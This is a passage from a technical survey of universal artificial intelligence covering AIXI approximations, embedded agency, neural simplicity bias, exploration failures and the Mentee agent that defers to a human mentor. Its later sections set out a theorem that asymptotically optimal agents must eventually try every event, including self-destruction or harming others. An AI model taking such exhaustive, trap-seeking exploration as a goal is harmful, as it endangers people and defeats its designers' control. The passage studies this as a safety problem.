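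Sterkenburg doubts that limit computability is worth much. An agent has to act at some point, so it needs a rule for when to stop refining its estimates. If that rule is computable, the whole agent is computable, and by Putnam's argument its predictions are no longer universal. If the rule is not computable, the agent cannot be implemented. The argument holds for guarantees that cover all computable worlds. An approximation may still do well in the worlds it encounters, but AIXI's theorems do not show that it will.

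### AIXItl and Monte Carlo AIXI

Hutter's own computable version, AIXI$tl$, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that use at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program is a candidate policy. In every cycle it outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Because a useless program can also output a high estimate, AIXI$tl$ searches through all proofs up to a fixed length before it starts to act, and admits only programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their own value in the mixture $\xi$. In each cycle it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

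There are about $2^l$ candidates, so a cycle takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. Even if programs are limited to 100 bits and a single step each, a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. AIXI$tl$ also ignores programs that act well but lack a proof. Its value is in showing that a computable agent can match every rival that works within the same limits and whose estimates are provably safe to trust. Hutter acknowledged that recasting the travelling salesman problem as a task for AIXI does not help solve it without an efficient approximation. The pessimistic agents of 2020 to 2022 are intractable for much the same reasons.

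*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), by Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Hutter, William Uther and David Silver, introduced the first approximation that could play games, an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW. Instead of considering all programs, the agent uses context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression that predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Each model can use more or fewer recent bits depending on what those bits are, and the algorithm averages over all such models up to a maximum depth, in time proportional to that depth. The agent also replaces the expectimax calculation with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and tries promising actions more often.

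The test games were small. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. Kuhn poker has a deck of three cards but still rewards bluffing. In another game, the agent had to find a goal on a four-by-four grid. The most demanding game was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts for points after eating a power pill.

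MC-AIXI-CTW is a single agent that learned several games from reward without knowing the rules of any of them. It considers a narrower range of hypotheses than AIXI does. With the settings for rock-paper-scissors, its predictions depend only on the last 32 bits of its history, so it cannot use anything that happened earlier. A robot that has to remember what it saw an hour ago would need a different model.

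### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans from scratch at every step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent that instead stores the results of its past decisions. The design was inspired by AlphaZero and MuZero, two DeepMind game-playing systems that train a neural network to predict the moves their own search will choose.

Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One is the familiar mixture $\xi$ over world-models. The other, $\zeta$, is a mixture over policies, and the agent updates it on its own actions as though it were watching somebody else. At each step it asks what would follow if it took a given action now and afterwards behaved as $\zeta$ predicts. It takes the action with the highest value under that assumption:

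$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a} Q_\xi^\zeta(h_{<t}, a),$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h_{<t}, a)$ is the value of taking $a$ and then following $\zeta$ in the mixture $\xi$. The agent optimises only one step. But the action it picks is at least as good as the behaviour that $\zeta$ predicted, and $\zeta$ then learns from that action. Over time the agent predicts better behaviour from itself, and its estimates of value rise accordingly.

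The example of the two doors with keyholes shows how this can go wrong. With ten steps left, AIXI looks through the keyholes first, because looking is worth 9 and going straight through door a is worth 8. Suppose that Self-AIXI expects to choose a door at random after looking. A random door yields 0.7 per step on average, so looking appears to be worth only $9 \times 0.7 = 6.3$, and the agent goes through door a. It would have chosen the right door after looking, but because it doesn't look, it doesn't find out that its prediction was wrong.

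Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, assuming that the agent's own policy is among the policies in $\zeta$ and that the agent is "sensible off-policy". The second condition means roughly that the agent does not fall much further short of the optimum after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. The doors example violates it, because the agent can make no further mistakes once door a has locked, but loses reward if it looks and then fails to use what it saw. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds outside a few exotic cases. Kim and Lee, citing a criticism by Cole Wyeth, call the proof's assumptions unjustified.

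They fix this by making the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. Every sequence of actions then has some chance of occurring, so the agent's estimates also become accurate for actions it would otherwise avoid. With this change, Self-AIXI comes within a margin of the best achievable value, and the margin depends on how often it acts at random. This result does not need the assumption about sensible behaviour, but the agent must keep acting at random forever.

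Catt and colleagues tested an approximation of Self-AIXI against a comparable approximation of AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two. Both used context-tree weighting for prediction and tree search to estimate values, so the experiments compared small agents on small problems.

### AIQI, an agent without a world-model

AIXI and Self-AIXI both predict what the world will do, but much of practical reinforcement learning is model-free: the agent learns directly which actions lead to high reward, without predicting its next observation. Whether such an agent could be optimal in general environments was a long-standing open problem, which Kim and Lee resolved in 2026 with AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction).

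AIQI applies Bayesian prediction to its own returns, where a return is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded to one of $M$ levels. For each possible action, it uses the history so far to predict the probability of each return. It then takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small probability $\tau$ it acts at random instead.

The agent learns the return of an action only after $H$ steps, so it cannot add a return to its record at every step and use the record immediately. Kim and Lee instead use $N$ predictors in rotation, with $N$ at least as large as $H$, and insert returns into each predictor's record only at every $N$-th step. Whenever a predictor is used, all the returns in its record are complete.

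Their main theorem is that, for any $\varepsilon$, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal. This means that in every environment of the class, with probability 1, its value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best value achievable from its current position. The settings are demanding. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires returns over 917 steps, recorded at least 1,307 steps apart and rounded to at least 10,000 levels. The agent may act at random at most once in 10,000 steps on average. It is not known how long the agent takes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value.

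The theorem also requires what game theorists call a grain of truth: the correct hypothesis must be among those the agent considers. This requirement is circular for AIQI because the returns depend on the agent's future actions, those actions depend on its predictor, and the predictor must already include the correct hypothesis about the returns.

AIQI is also weaker than AIXI when it learns from somebody else's behaviour. Suppose a perfect run of moves earns 1, a run that starts correctly but later goes wrong earns 0, and a run with a wrong first move always earns 0.2. A beginner who starts correctly completes the run one time in ten. From the beginner's records, AIQI learns that the correct first move is worth 0.1 and a wrong one 0.2, so it chooses a wrong first move. The 0.1 reflects the beginner's later mistakes, whereas AIXI would work out from the same records what happens when every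 move is right. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even where another policy would learn to act optimally. Hutter's theorem guarantees that AIXI succeeds in such cases.

Kim and Lee tested AIQI with context-tree weighting against MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid, with eight runs per game. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time because it does no tree search. MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play in these games with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiments do not test the theorem, since AIQI looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead and left out the extra spacing between returns that the proof requires.

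### An agent outside its world

AIXI can model agents simpler than itself, but not its equals. If two copies of AIXI play a game against each other, each copy's environment includes the other, which is incomputable. The true environment is therefore not among either copy's hypotheses, and the guarantees no longer apply.

AIXI also cannot model itself. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) compares an agent such as AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, is larger than it, and interacts with it only through the buttons and the screen. A real agent is smaller than its world and made of the same material, and the world can change it. This objection is often called the charge of dualism, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter.

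The difference matters when something might alter the agent. Suppose AIXI controls a robot that can walk past a magnet strong enough to scramble its memory. AIXI can learn that the robot's camera goes dark near magnets. But when it calculates the value of walking past, it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, because its equation takes a maximum at each one. None of its hypotheses describes a world in which the magnet changes how it chooses.

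An obvious repair is to treat actions as part of the data, applying Solomonoff's mixture to the whole record of actions and percepts as if one program had produced both. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied such an agent, which they call Joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers had generally assumed that this approach would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

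Joint AIXI's actions come from a process harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. They then take a very simple world, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. AIXI's usual mixture includes this copying rule among its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the correct rewards never falls below the rule's prior weight. For Joint AIXI, that probability falls towards zero on some sequences of actions, and the agent never becomes reliably confident that the reward copies the action.

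The cause of the failure is the missing probability in a semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter show that dividing the predictions by their total at each step is enough for the agent to learn any deterministic world, whatever actions are taken. So in the copying world, the unnormalised mixture keeps assigning probability to the chance that no further symbol will come, not to the wrong reward. Whether normalising also works in random worlds is an open question, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. The failure may never occur in practice, because it requires incomputable sequences of actions that Joint AIXI might never choose. They have shown that Joint AIXI lacks a guarantee, but not that it behaves badly.

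### Hypotheses that include the agent

A more thorough repair uses reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably output, even when the program can consult the same oracle. This could create a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering such questions at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

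A version of AIXI with access to such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents with the same access, including agents like itself. It is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so it has a grain of truth. One reflective oracle is also limit computable, which gives this agent an anytime algorithm. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own program. They are less convinced by a more radical 2012 proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, which describes the agent as only a set of bits in the world's computation. The proposal captures every problem of embeddedness, but they think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

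*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, combines reflective oracles with Self-AIXI, so that the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers. The paper suggests that people plan this way too, since they plan later actions without knowing which strategy they will follow.

Meulemans and colleagues take this furthest, with an agent whose hypotheses are whole universes that specify its actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates on both, and reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among its hypotheses. Two such agents can then predict each other consistently, although each prediction depends on the other.

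This changes what the agent does as well as what it believes, because its own choice becomes evidence about the world. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each receives 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 1 and the other receives nothing. An agent that treats the other's move as fixed always defects, since defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other does. An agent that expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability $p$ values cooperation at $0.6p$ and defection at $0.2p + (1-p)$. It cooperates if $p$ is above about 0.71.

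A preference for short programs makes such beliefs natural. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing a universe's two agents takes little more than 1,000 bits if they are copies, but about 2,000 if they are unrelated policies of that size. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

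Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should reason like this. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, and one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for embedded agents. Their framework solves the problem of self-prediction whichever view is right, but a reader who favours the causal view will think that it gives the wrong advice in the prisoner's dilemma. The framework also does not address Demski and Garrabrant's point about size, because the agent can predict itself only with an oracle that no physical machine contains.

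### Do neural networks resemble AIXI?

AIXI cannot be built, so it is relevant to real systems only if they resemble it in some way. One argument that they do is that neural networks, like AIXI, favour simple hypotheses.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; journal version 2025), by Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis, is the best-known evidence that neural networks are biased toward simplicity before they see any data. As Sterkenburg recounts, Mingard and colleagues studied fully connected networks that compute Boolean functions, which map a list of yes-or-no inputs to a yes or a no. They set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than they would if every function were equally likely, in which case nearly all would look like random noise. A function's probability fell roughly as 2 to the minus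 its complexity. The result did not depend much on how they drew the parameters.

This preference has the same form as the universal prior, and Mingard and colleagues point out its similarity to Solomonoff induction. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) strengthens the link by showing that keeping a network's weights small already amounts to a strong preference for algorithmic simplicity. But the same paper identifies dependence on a programming language as the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory.

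Sterkenburg accepts the experimental finding but rejects most of the inference. Mingard and colleagues could not measure Kolmogorov complexity, so they used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which exploits repeated patterns. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, a short program can print a million digits of pi, but the digits contain almost no repeated patterns for a Lempel–Ziv compressor to use. Every predictor also favours whatever is short in some description language, so a network's simplicity bias need not be Solomonoff's. And Solomonoff's guarantee comes from giving every computable hypothesis some weight, which no computable learner can do. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to ask which data a network's particular bias suits.

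Despite his criticism, the finding supports the limited claim that Solomonoff's prior is a reasonable first sketch of how some networks generalise from examples. But AIXI also plans, and experiments on randomly chosen Boolean functions involve no actions, rewards or plans, so they cannot show that a trained network does anything similar to planning.

Current training methods do not obviously supply the missing part. Meulemans and colleagues observe that developers of language-model agents usually train a predictor first and then adjust it with model-free reinforcement learning, which reinforces what earned reward in the past. The policy starts from the predictor, but the agent does not use it to forecast the results of its actions the way AIXI would. AIQI shows that an agent can approach optimal behaviour without an explicit world-model, but its proof assumes exact Bayesian prediction and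 unlimited experience, neither of which holds for a trained network.

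## Why AIXI may fail to learn, and why thorough exploration is dangerous

AIXI does not always learn to act well, even with exact Bayesian prediction and unlimited experience. It explores only when its current beliefs imply that the information will bring more reward than it gives up by exploring, so it can stop exploring too early.

Hutter conjectured in his 2005 book that AIXI's value would, on average over its lifetime, approach the best achievable value in every computable world. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), he proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets this standard, and the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The result was surprising because researchers normally assumed that Bayesian agents balance exploration against reward in a principled way.

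### When a Bayesian agent stops looking

Suppose the robot that always turns left earns 0.5 at every step. Turning right has an expected reward of only 0.2, because only the 5-bit model, which has a weight of 0.2, predicts any reward there. AIXI therefore keeps turning left. If the 5-bit model is true, AIXI loses half the available reward forever.

An agent can also give up on a test that would lose it almost no reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that can be pictured as two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The right lever either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on. The agent assigns a prior weight of one half to "never" and spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, with less weight on later ones.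 Its discount factor is 0.9.

At the first step, the right lever is worth a try. There is a 0.25 probability that it already gives a reward, which would give a value of 1. Otherwise the agent loses one step's reward and returns to the left lever, for a value of 0.45. The expected value of trying the right lever is therefore 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the left lever. Suppose instead that the agent tries the right lever at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will ever give a reward is now 1/103, and another try has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent pulls the left lever from then on, even if the right one starts to give a reward at step 1,000.

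Some recent guarantees for Bayesian agents have the same limitation. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their embedded agents eventually play near-best responses to their own beliefs, which is weaker than playing near-best responses to the true world.

### The dogmatic prior

Both examples use small sets of hypotheses with convenient weights. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a prior over all computable worlds can leave AIXI doing almost no exploration.

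Their construction starts with any computable policy $\pi$, however bad. Let it be a robot's policy of standing still, and suppose that the ordinary mixture $\xi$ predicts a reward of 0.1 per step for this. The next ingredient is a world-model $\nu$ that makes the same predictions as $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it predicts a reward of 0 for ever. The new mixture gives this model most of the weight:

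$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Every computable world still has positive weight through $\xi$, so $\xi'$ is a legitimate universal mixture. Its coefficients may add up to less than 1 because AIXI's mixture only has to be a semimeasure. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent's belief in $\nu$ is about 0.99.

If the robot moves, $\nu$ predicts no further reward, and $\xi$ can add at most its own weight of 0.0099 to the expected value. Standing still is worth 0.1 under both, so the robot stands still. The same argument applies to any policy whose expected value stays above $\varepsilon$. AIXI departs from the policy only when it expects almost no reward from following it.

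The robot never corrects its mistake. Standing still, like always turning left, produces no evidence about the alternatives, so the relative weights of $\nu$ and $\xi$ never change. The robot could refute $\nu$ only by doing something other than standing still, and its belief in $\nu$ keeps it from doing so.

Leike and Hutter also calculate how unusual the universal machine behind such a prior has to be. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it needs at most seven extra bits to run any program written for the original machine. If the policy is simple, the original machine can also imitate the new one with a short interpreter. Short interpreters were the reason for thinking that the choice of machine hardly matters. That reasoning holds for prediction, where seven extra bits allow at most seven more mistakes in a deterministic world, but the same seven bits can leave AIXI doing nothing for its whole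 lifetime.

The prior can make AIXI fail even at pure prediction. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about $\pi$ averages 1/3 per step, less than it would by flipping a coin. It would do well if it cared only about the next reward, because predicted punishments in the distant future would then have no effect. Dogmatic priors can also keep AIXI at one slot machine or in one loop of states if the reward there is not too close to zero. However, Hutter's earlier theorem still guarantees success in ergodic Markov decision processes when the agent becomes ever more far-sighted.

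A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. Its universal machine scrambles the agent's actions with $m$ random bits before passing them to the world. The predicted rewards do not depend on what the agent does, so every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, because each of its programs is more than $m$ bits long.

In both cases Leike and Hutter deliberately choose a machine that makes AIXI behave badly. They do not show that an ordinary programming language would give AIXI a dogmatic prior, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude such machines. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller looked in 2010 for a stable weighting of universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. Orseau's result covers every fixed prior, so it does not depend on an unlucky choice.

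### What remains of AIXI's optimality

AIXI's Pareto optimality means little, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. To prove this, Leike and Hutter suppose that some rival does at least as well as a policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Another environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to contain one history and one action.

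The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence has a different weakness, which is that an agent's score depends on the reference machine. An AIXI built on one machine can be scored with a mixture that gives weight 0.999 to a world where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With a suitable dogmatic prior, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

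Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that no substantial optimality result for it is independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. AIXI still learns to predict the value of its own policy, but there is no guarantee that this policy is good.

### Optimality in the long run

If the prior's bias persists because the agent explores too little, an obvious remedy is to make it explore more. The standard for judging such agents is asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter defined in two versions. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class, its shortfall from the best achievable value disappears with probability 1:

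$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0.$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero.

Only the weak standard allows serious mistakes to continue indefinitely. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and the agent plays the bad one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 bad choices in its first million steps, and its average shortfall tends to zero, so its behaviour here meets the weak standard. But with a discount factor of 0.9, its value is at least 0.1 too low at each of those steps, however late they come, so it fails the strong standard.

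Both versions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent that ruins itself at the first step, and receives a reward of 0 from then on whatever it does, is therefore asymptotically optimal. The standard measures whether an agent learns, but not whether it avoids traps.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, for any computable discount function. Their proof starts with a world where "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that approaches the optimum in this world must reach a time after which it never plays "down" 29 times in a row. A second world is identical except that, after this time, 29 consecutive downs unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never discovers this reward, although unlocking it is worth about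 0.75, compared with 0.5 for always playing "up".

No computable deterministic policy meets even the weak standard, because for any such policy one can construct a world that rewards only departures from it. If the agent's effective horizon grows in proportion to its age, no deterministic policy meets the standard, computable or not. Thorough exploration then has to last for a substantial fraction of the agent's current age.

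A randomized agent can avoid the result about strong optimality. For example, an agent might explore with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, so that it explores ever more rarely but never stops. This is not enough, because a world may reveal something important only at extremely rare moments, when the agent is unlikely to be exploring, so the agent needs a way to choose what to explore.

### Optimism and Thompson sampling

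One approach is to assume the best. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, define an agent with a finite set of deterministic world-models. It finds the model in which it could earn the most, follows the best policy for that model, and switches models when experience contradicts it. The robot from the first example would ignore the four-to-one odds against the 5-bit model and turn right immediately, because that model predicts a reward of 1.

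The agent learns because its optimistic predictions can be wrong only finitely often. Each wrong prediction eliminates a world-model from a finite set. If a model's predictions are never wrong, the agent receives the reward predicted by that model, which is at least as much as the best policy could earn in the true world. The same argument limits the number of bad steps. With ten models and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's value is more than 0.1 below the optimum on at most about 2,300 steps.

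In a random world, a wrong model may never become strictly impossible, so the agent instead discards any model that gives the history less than a fraction $z$ of the probability the best-fitting model gives it. The agent can discard the true model by bad luck, but with ten models and $z = 0.001$ the guarantee still holds with a probability of at least 99.1%.

Sunehag and Hutter extend the method to some infinite sets, but not to all computable worlds. There, for any action whatever, some program that fits the history promises a reward of 1 for ever afterwards. The best case is always perfect and cannot guide a choice. (The pessimistic agents of 2020 onwards assume the worst case over a set of models instead.)

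Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for problems like choosing between slot machines, does work with all computable worlds. In the version from *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent draws one world-model at random according to its current beliefs, acts for one effective horizon as if that model were true, and then draws again. The robot turns right with probability 0.2 at each draw, so the chance that it has never turned right after 20 draws is about 1%.

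The true world always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and becomes familiar with the best policy. Leike points out that this also exposes models that predict too little reward, because the actual rewards turn out higher. Models that predict too much reward fail when the agent draws them and tries the policy that is best under them.

Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, which means that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class. Large shortfalls can still recur forever, as long as their probability goes to zero. They also proved that Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. The agent commits to a plan for a whole horizon, and in one of their examples it starts a losing plan infinitely often, with a shortfall of at least 0.045 each time if the discount factor is 0.9. They left open whether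 Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, although later papers by Cohen, Catt and Hutter list it as such.

The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99. Of 1,000 others, one always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and loses 10 units of reward compared with a player who knows the best machine. Thompson sampling searches for the best machine and loses about 500. Leike and colleagues prove that, given suitable discounting, its average loss per step still goes to zero in worlds where the effects of past mistakes fade, a condition that traps violate.

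### BayesExp and Inq

Thompson sampling tests only policies that might be optimal. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, instead seeks information directly. It measures the information gain from an observation as the KL divergence of its updated beliefs from its previous beliefs.

If the robot turns right and the 5-bit model is true, that model's weight rises from 0.2 to 1 and the gain is $\ln 5$, about 1.61. If the 3-bit model is true, the gain is only about 0.22. The expected gain is $0.2 \times 1.61 + 0.8 \times 0.22$, about 0.50. After that the robot has nothing left to learn, so 0.50 is the most it can expect to learn in total.

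BayesExp explores for an effective horizon whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. If the prior has finite entropy, the total expected information gain is finite, so exploration periods become rarer. Between these periods, the agent's beliefs about every course of action are nearly accurate. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age.

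Whether any agent could meet the strong standard in all computable worlds, random ones included, remained open until Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length $m$. An expedition is the plan for the next $m$ steps with the highest expected information gain. Inq takes an expedition's next action with probability

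$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expected gain and $\eta$ is a constant. Otherwise it does what AIXI would do. The first term keeps the total probability of exploring from exceeding 1.

Inq decides at each step whether to explore, without committing to finish an expedition. It can also continue an expedition that it could have started several steps ago. If it committed to long expeditions, its value would repeatedly drop sharply, and it would fail the strong standard. But deciding step by step makes long expeditions extremely rare. For a ten-step expedition, the probability of choosing to follow it is at most 1/1,100 at each step, so the chance of choosing to follow it all the way is below one in $10^{30}$.

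Inq has an infinite lifetime, so if its chance of following some expedition stayed above a fixed level, it would complete that expedition infinitely often and gain infinite information, which a finite-entropy prior rules out. The expected information gain from even the most informative expedition therefore falls to zero. Inq's predictions about every course of action then become accurate over any fixed number of steps, and its chance of exploring falls to zero. The proof requires an effective horizon that does not keep growing. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unlimited horizon can meet the strong standard.

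They tested approximations of these agents on square grids where a single cell gave a reward three times out of four. On a 10-by-10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well over 50 runs. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, which often sampled an environment where the reward was beyond its six-step planning limit and then moved at random. The grids contained no traps, so the experiments tested how well the agents explored but not how exploration might harm them.

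### The curiosity theorem

In the robot's case, with $\eta = 1$, Inq turns right at the first step with a probability of at least one half, although it assigns an 80% probability to this ending all reward. Leike and Hutter had already noted that BayesExp must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Leike and colleagues warned that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore all the traps, because one of them might contain treasure.

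In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this warning. Their theorem relies on the "No Heaven" assumption, which says that in the true environment, the agent's value eventually stays below 1 by some fixed margin. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly the whole of its effective horizon. Without this assumption, the agent could reach a "heaven" where its value is already so close to the maximum that it has nothing better to look for.

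Under the assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent causes, with probability 1, every conceivable event either to happen or to become inaccessible. An event is any condition on the agent's complete history. It is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which some computable plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. It becomes inaccessible when such situations stop recurring.

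The main step in the proof is to show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries everything. Take any computable ten-step plan and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and suppose the agent carries out the plan there exactly three times. Some computable world behaves exactly like the true one until the fourth attempt, and then gives a reward of 1 for ever. The agent never makes that attempt, so its experience is the same in both worlds. In the second world, it misses the chance to earn this reward each time the situation recurs, so its value does not approach the optimum. But a strongly asymptotically optimal agent's value must approach the optimum in every computable world. The agent must therefore carry out the plan a fourth time and, by the same argument, infinitely often.

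If the plan has at least a 1% chance of causing an event each time it is tried, the chance that the event has not happened after 100 attempts is at most 37%. After 1,000 attempts it is at most about 0.004%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

The paper's title comes from applying this to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Either the agent is eventually destroyed, or it reaches a point where it has no recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program that cannot destroy itself is not incapacitated in any ordinary sense, but a person or an autopilot in that position would have lost a lot of ability. Cohen and colleagues compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that a patient could use even a pen for self-harm.

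The paper deliberately leaves "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. It could also mean whatever a particular person reading the history would recognise as destruction. The theorem holds for each of these definitions, and also for events that harm others but leave the agent intact.

A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, where "regularly" means for a positive share of the agent's time in the long run. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in the relevant sense, even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

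The theorem sets no limit on how long "eventually" can be. Inq's chance of completing a ten-step expedition shows that it can be very long, and an agent could run for many human lifetimes without trying a particular dangerous plan. The theorem also applies to agents that are guaranteed to succeed in every computable world, and no practical system has that guarantee. It is an argument against making asymptotic optimality a design goal. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful, but asymptotic optimality would have required him to jump eventually.

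Given this danger, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks more sensible. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. But how cautious AIXI is still depends on its prior, and with a different prior, the robot could go right at once.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. When Mentee defers, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, Mentee acts like AIXI and maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. The mentor can be a person or an existing program. It need not be close to optimal, but the designers must trust it not to cause the disasters they fear.

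Mentee has beliefs about the mentor's policy as well as about the world. It estimates how much it would learn about both by letting the mentor act for the next $m$ steps, and defers with a probability that increases with the expected gain. The formula is close to Inq's. The important difference is that Inq considers the most informative plan available, whereas Mentee considers only what the mentor would probably do. If the mentor never turns right, Mentee's exploration never takes it there. (The pessimistic agent of 2020 uses another rule for asking for help.)

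Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an agent with a bounded horizon, the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Always deferring would trivially match the mentor, but it would use up the mentor's time and prevent Mentee from doing better. Vanessa Kosoy had earlier designed an agent for finite Markov decision processes that takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. That rule doesn't help in a world where the same state may never recur.

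A simpler arrangement would let the agent propose actions and the mentor veto them. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises. They doubt that a mentor always can, since it may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because the sequence is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed that sequence.

In their experiment, the agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. Cells that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 were as common as traps but at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. It deferred to the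 mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

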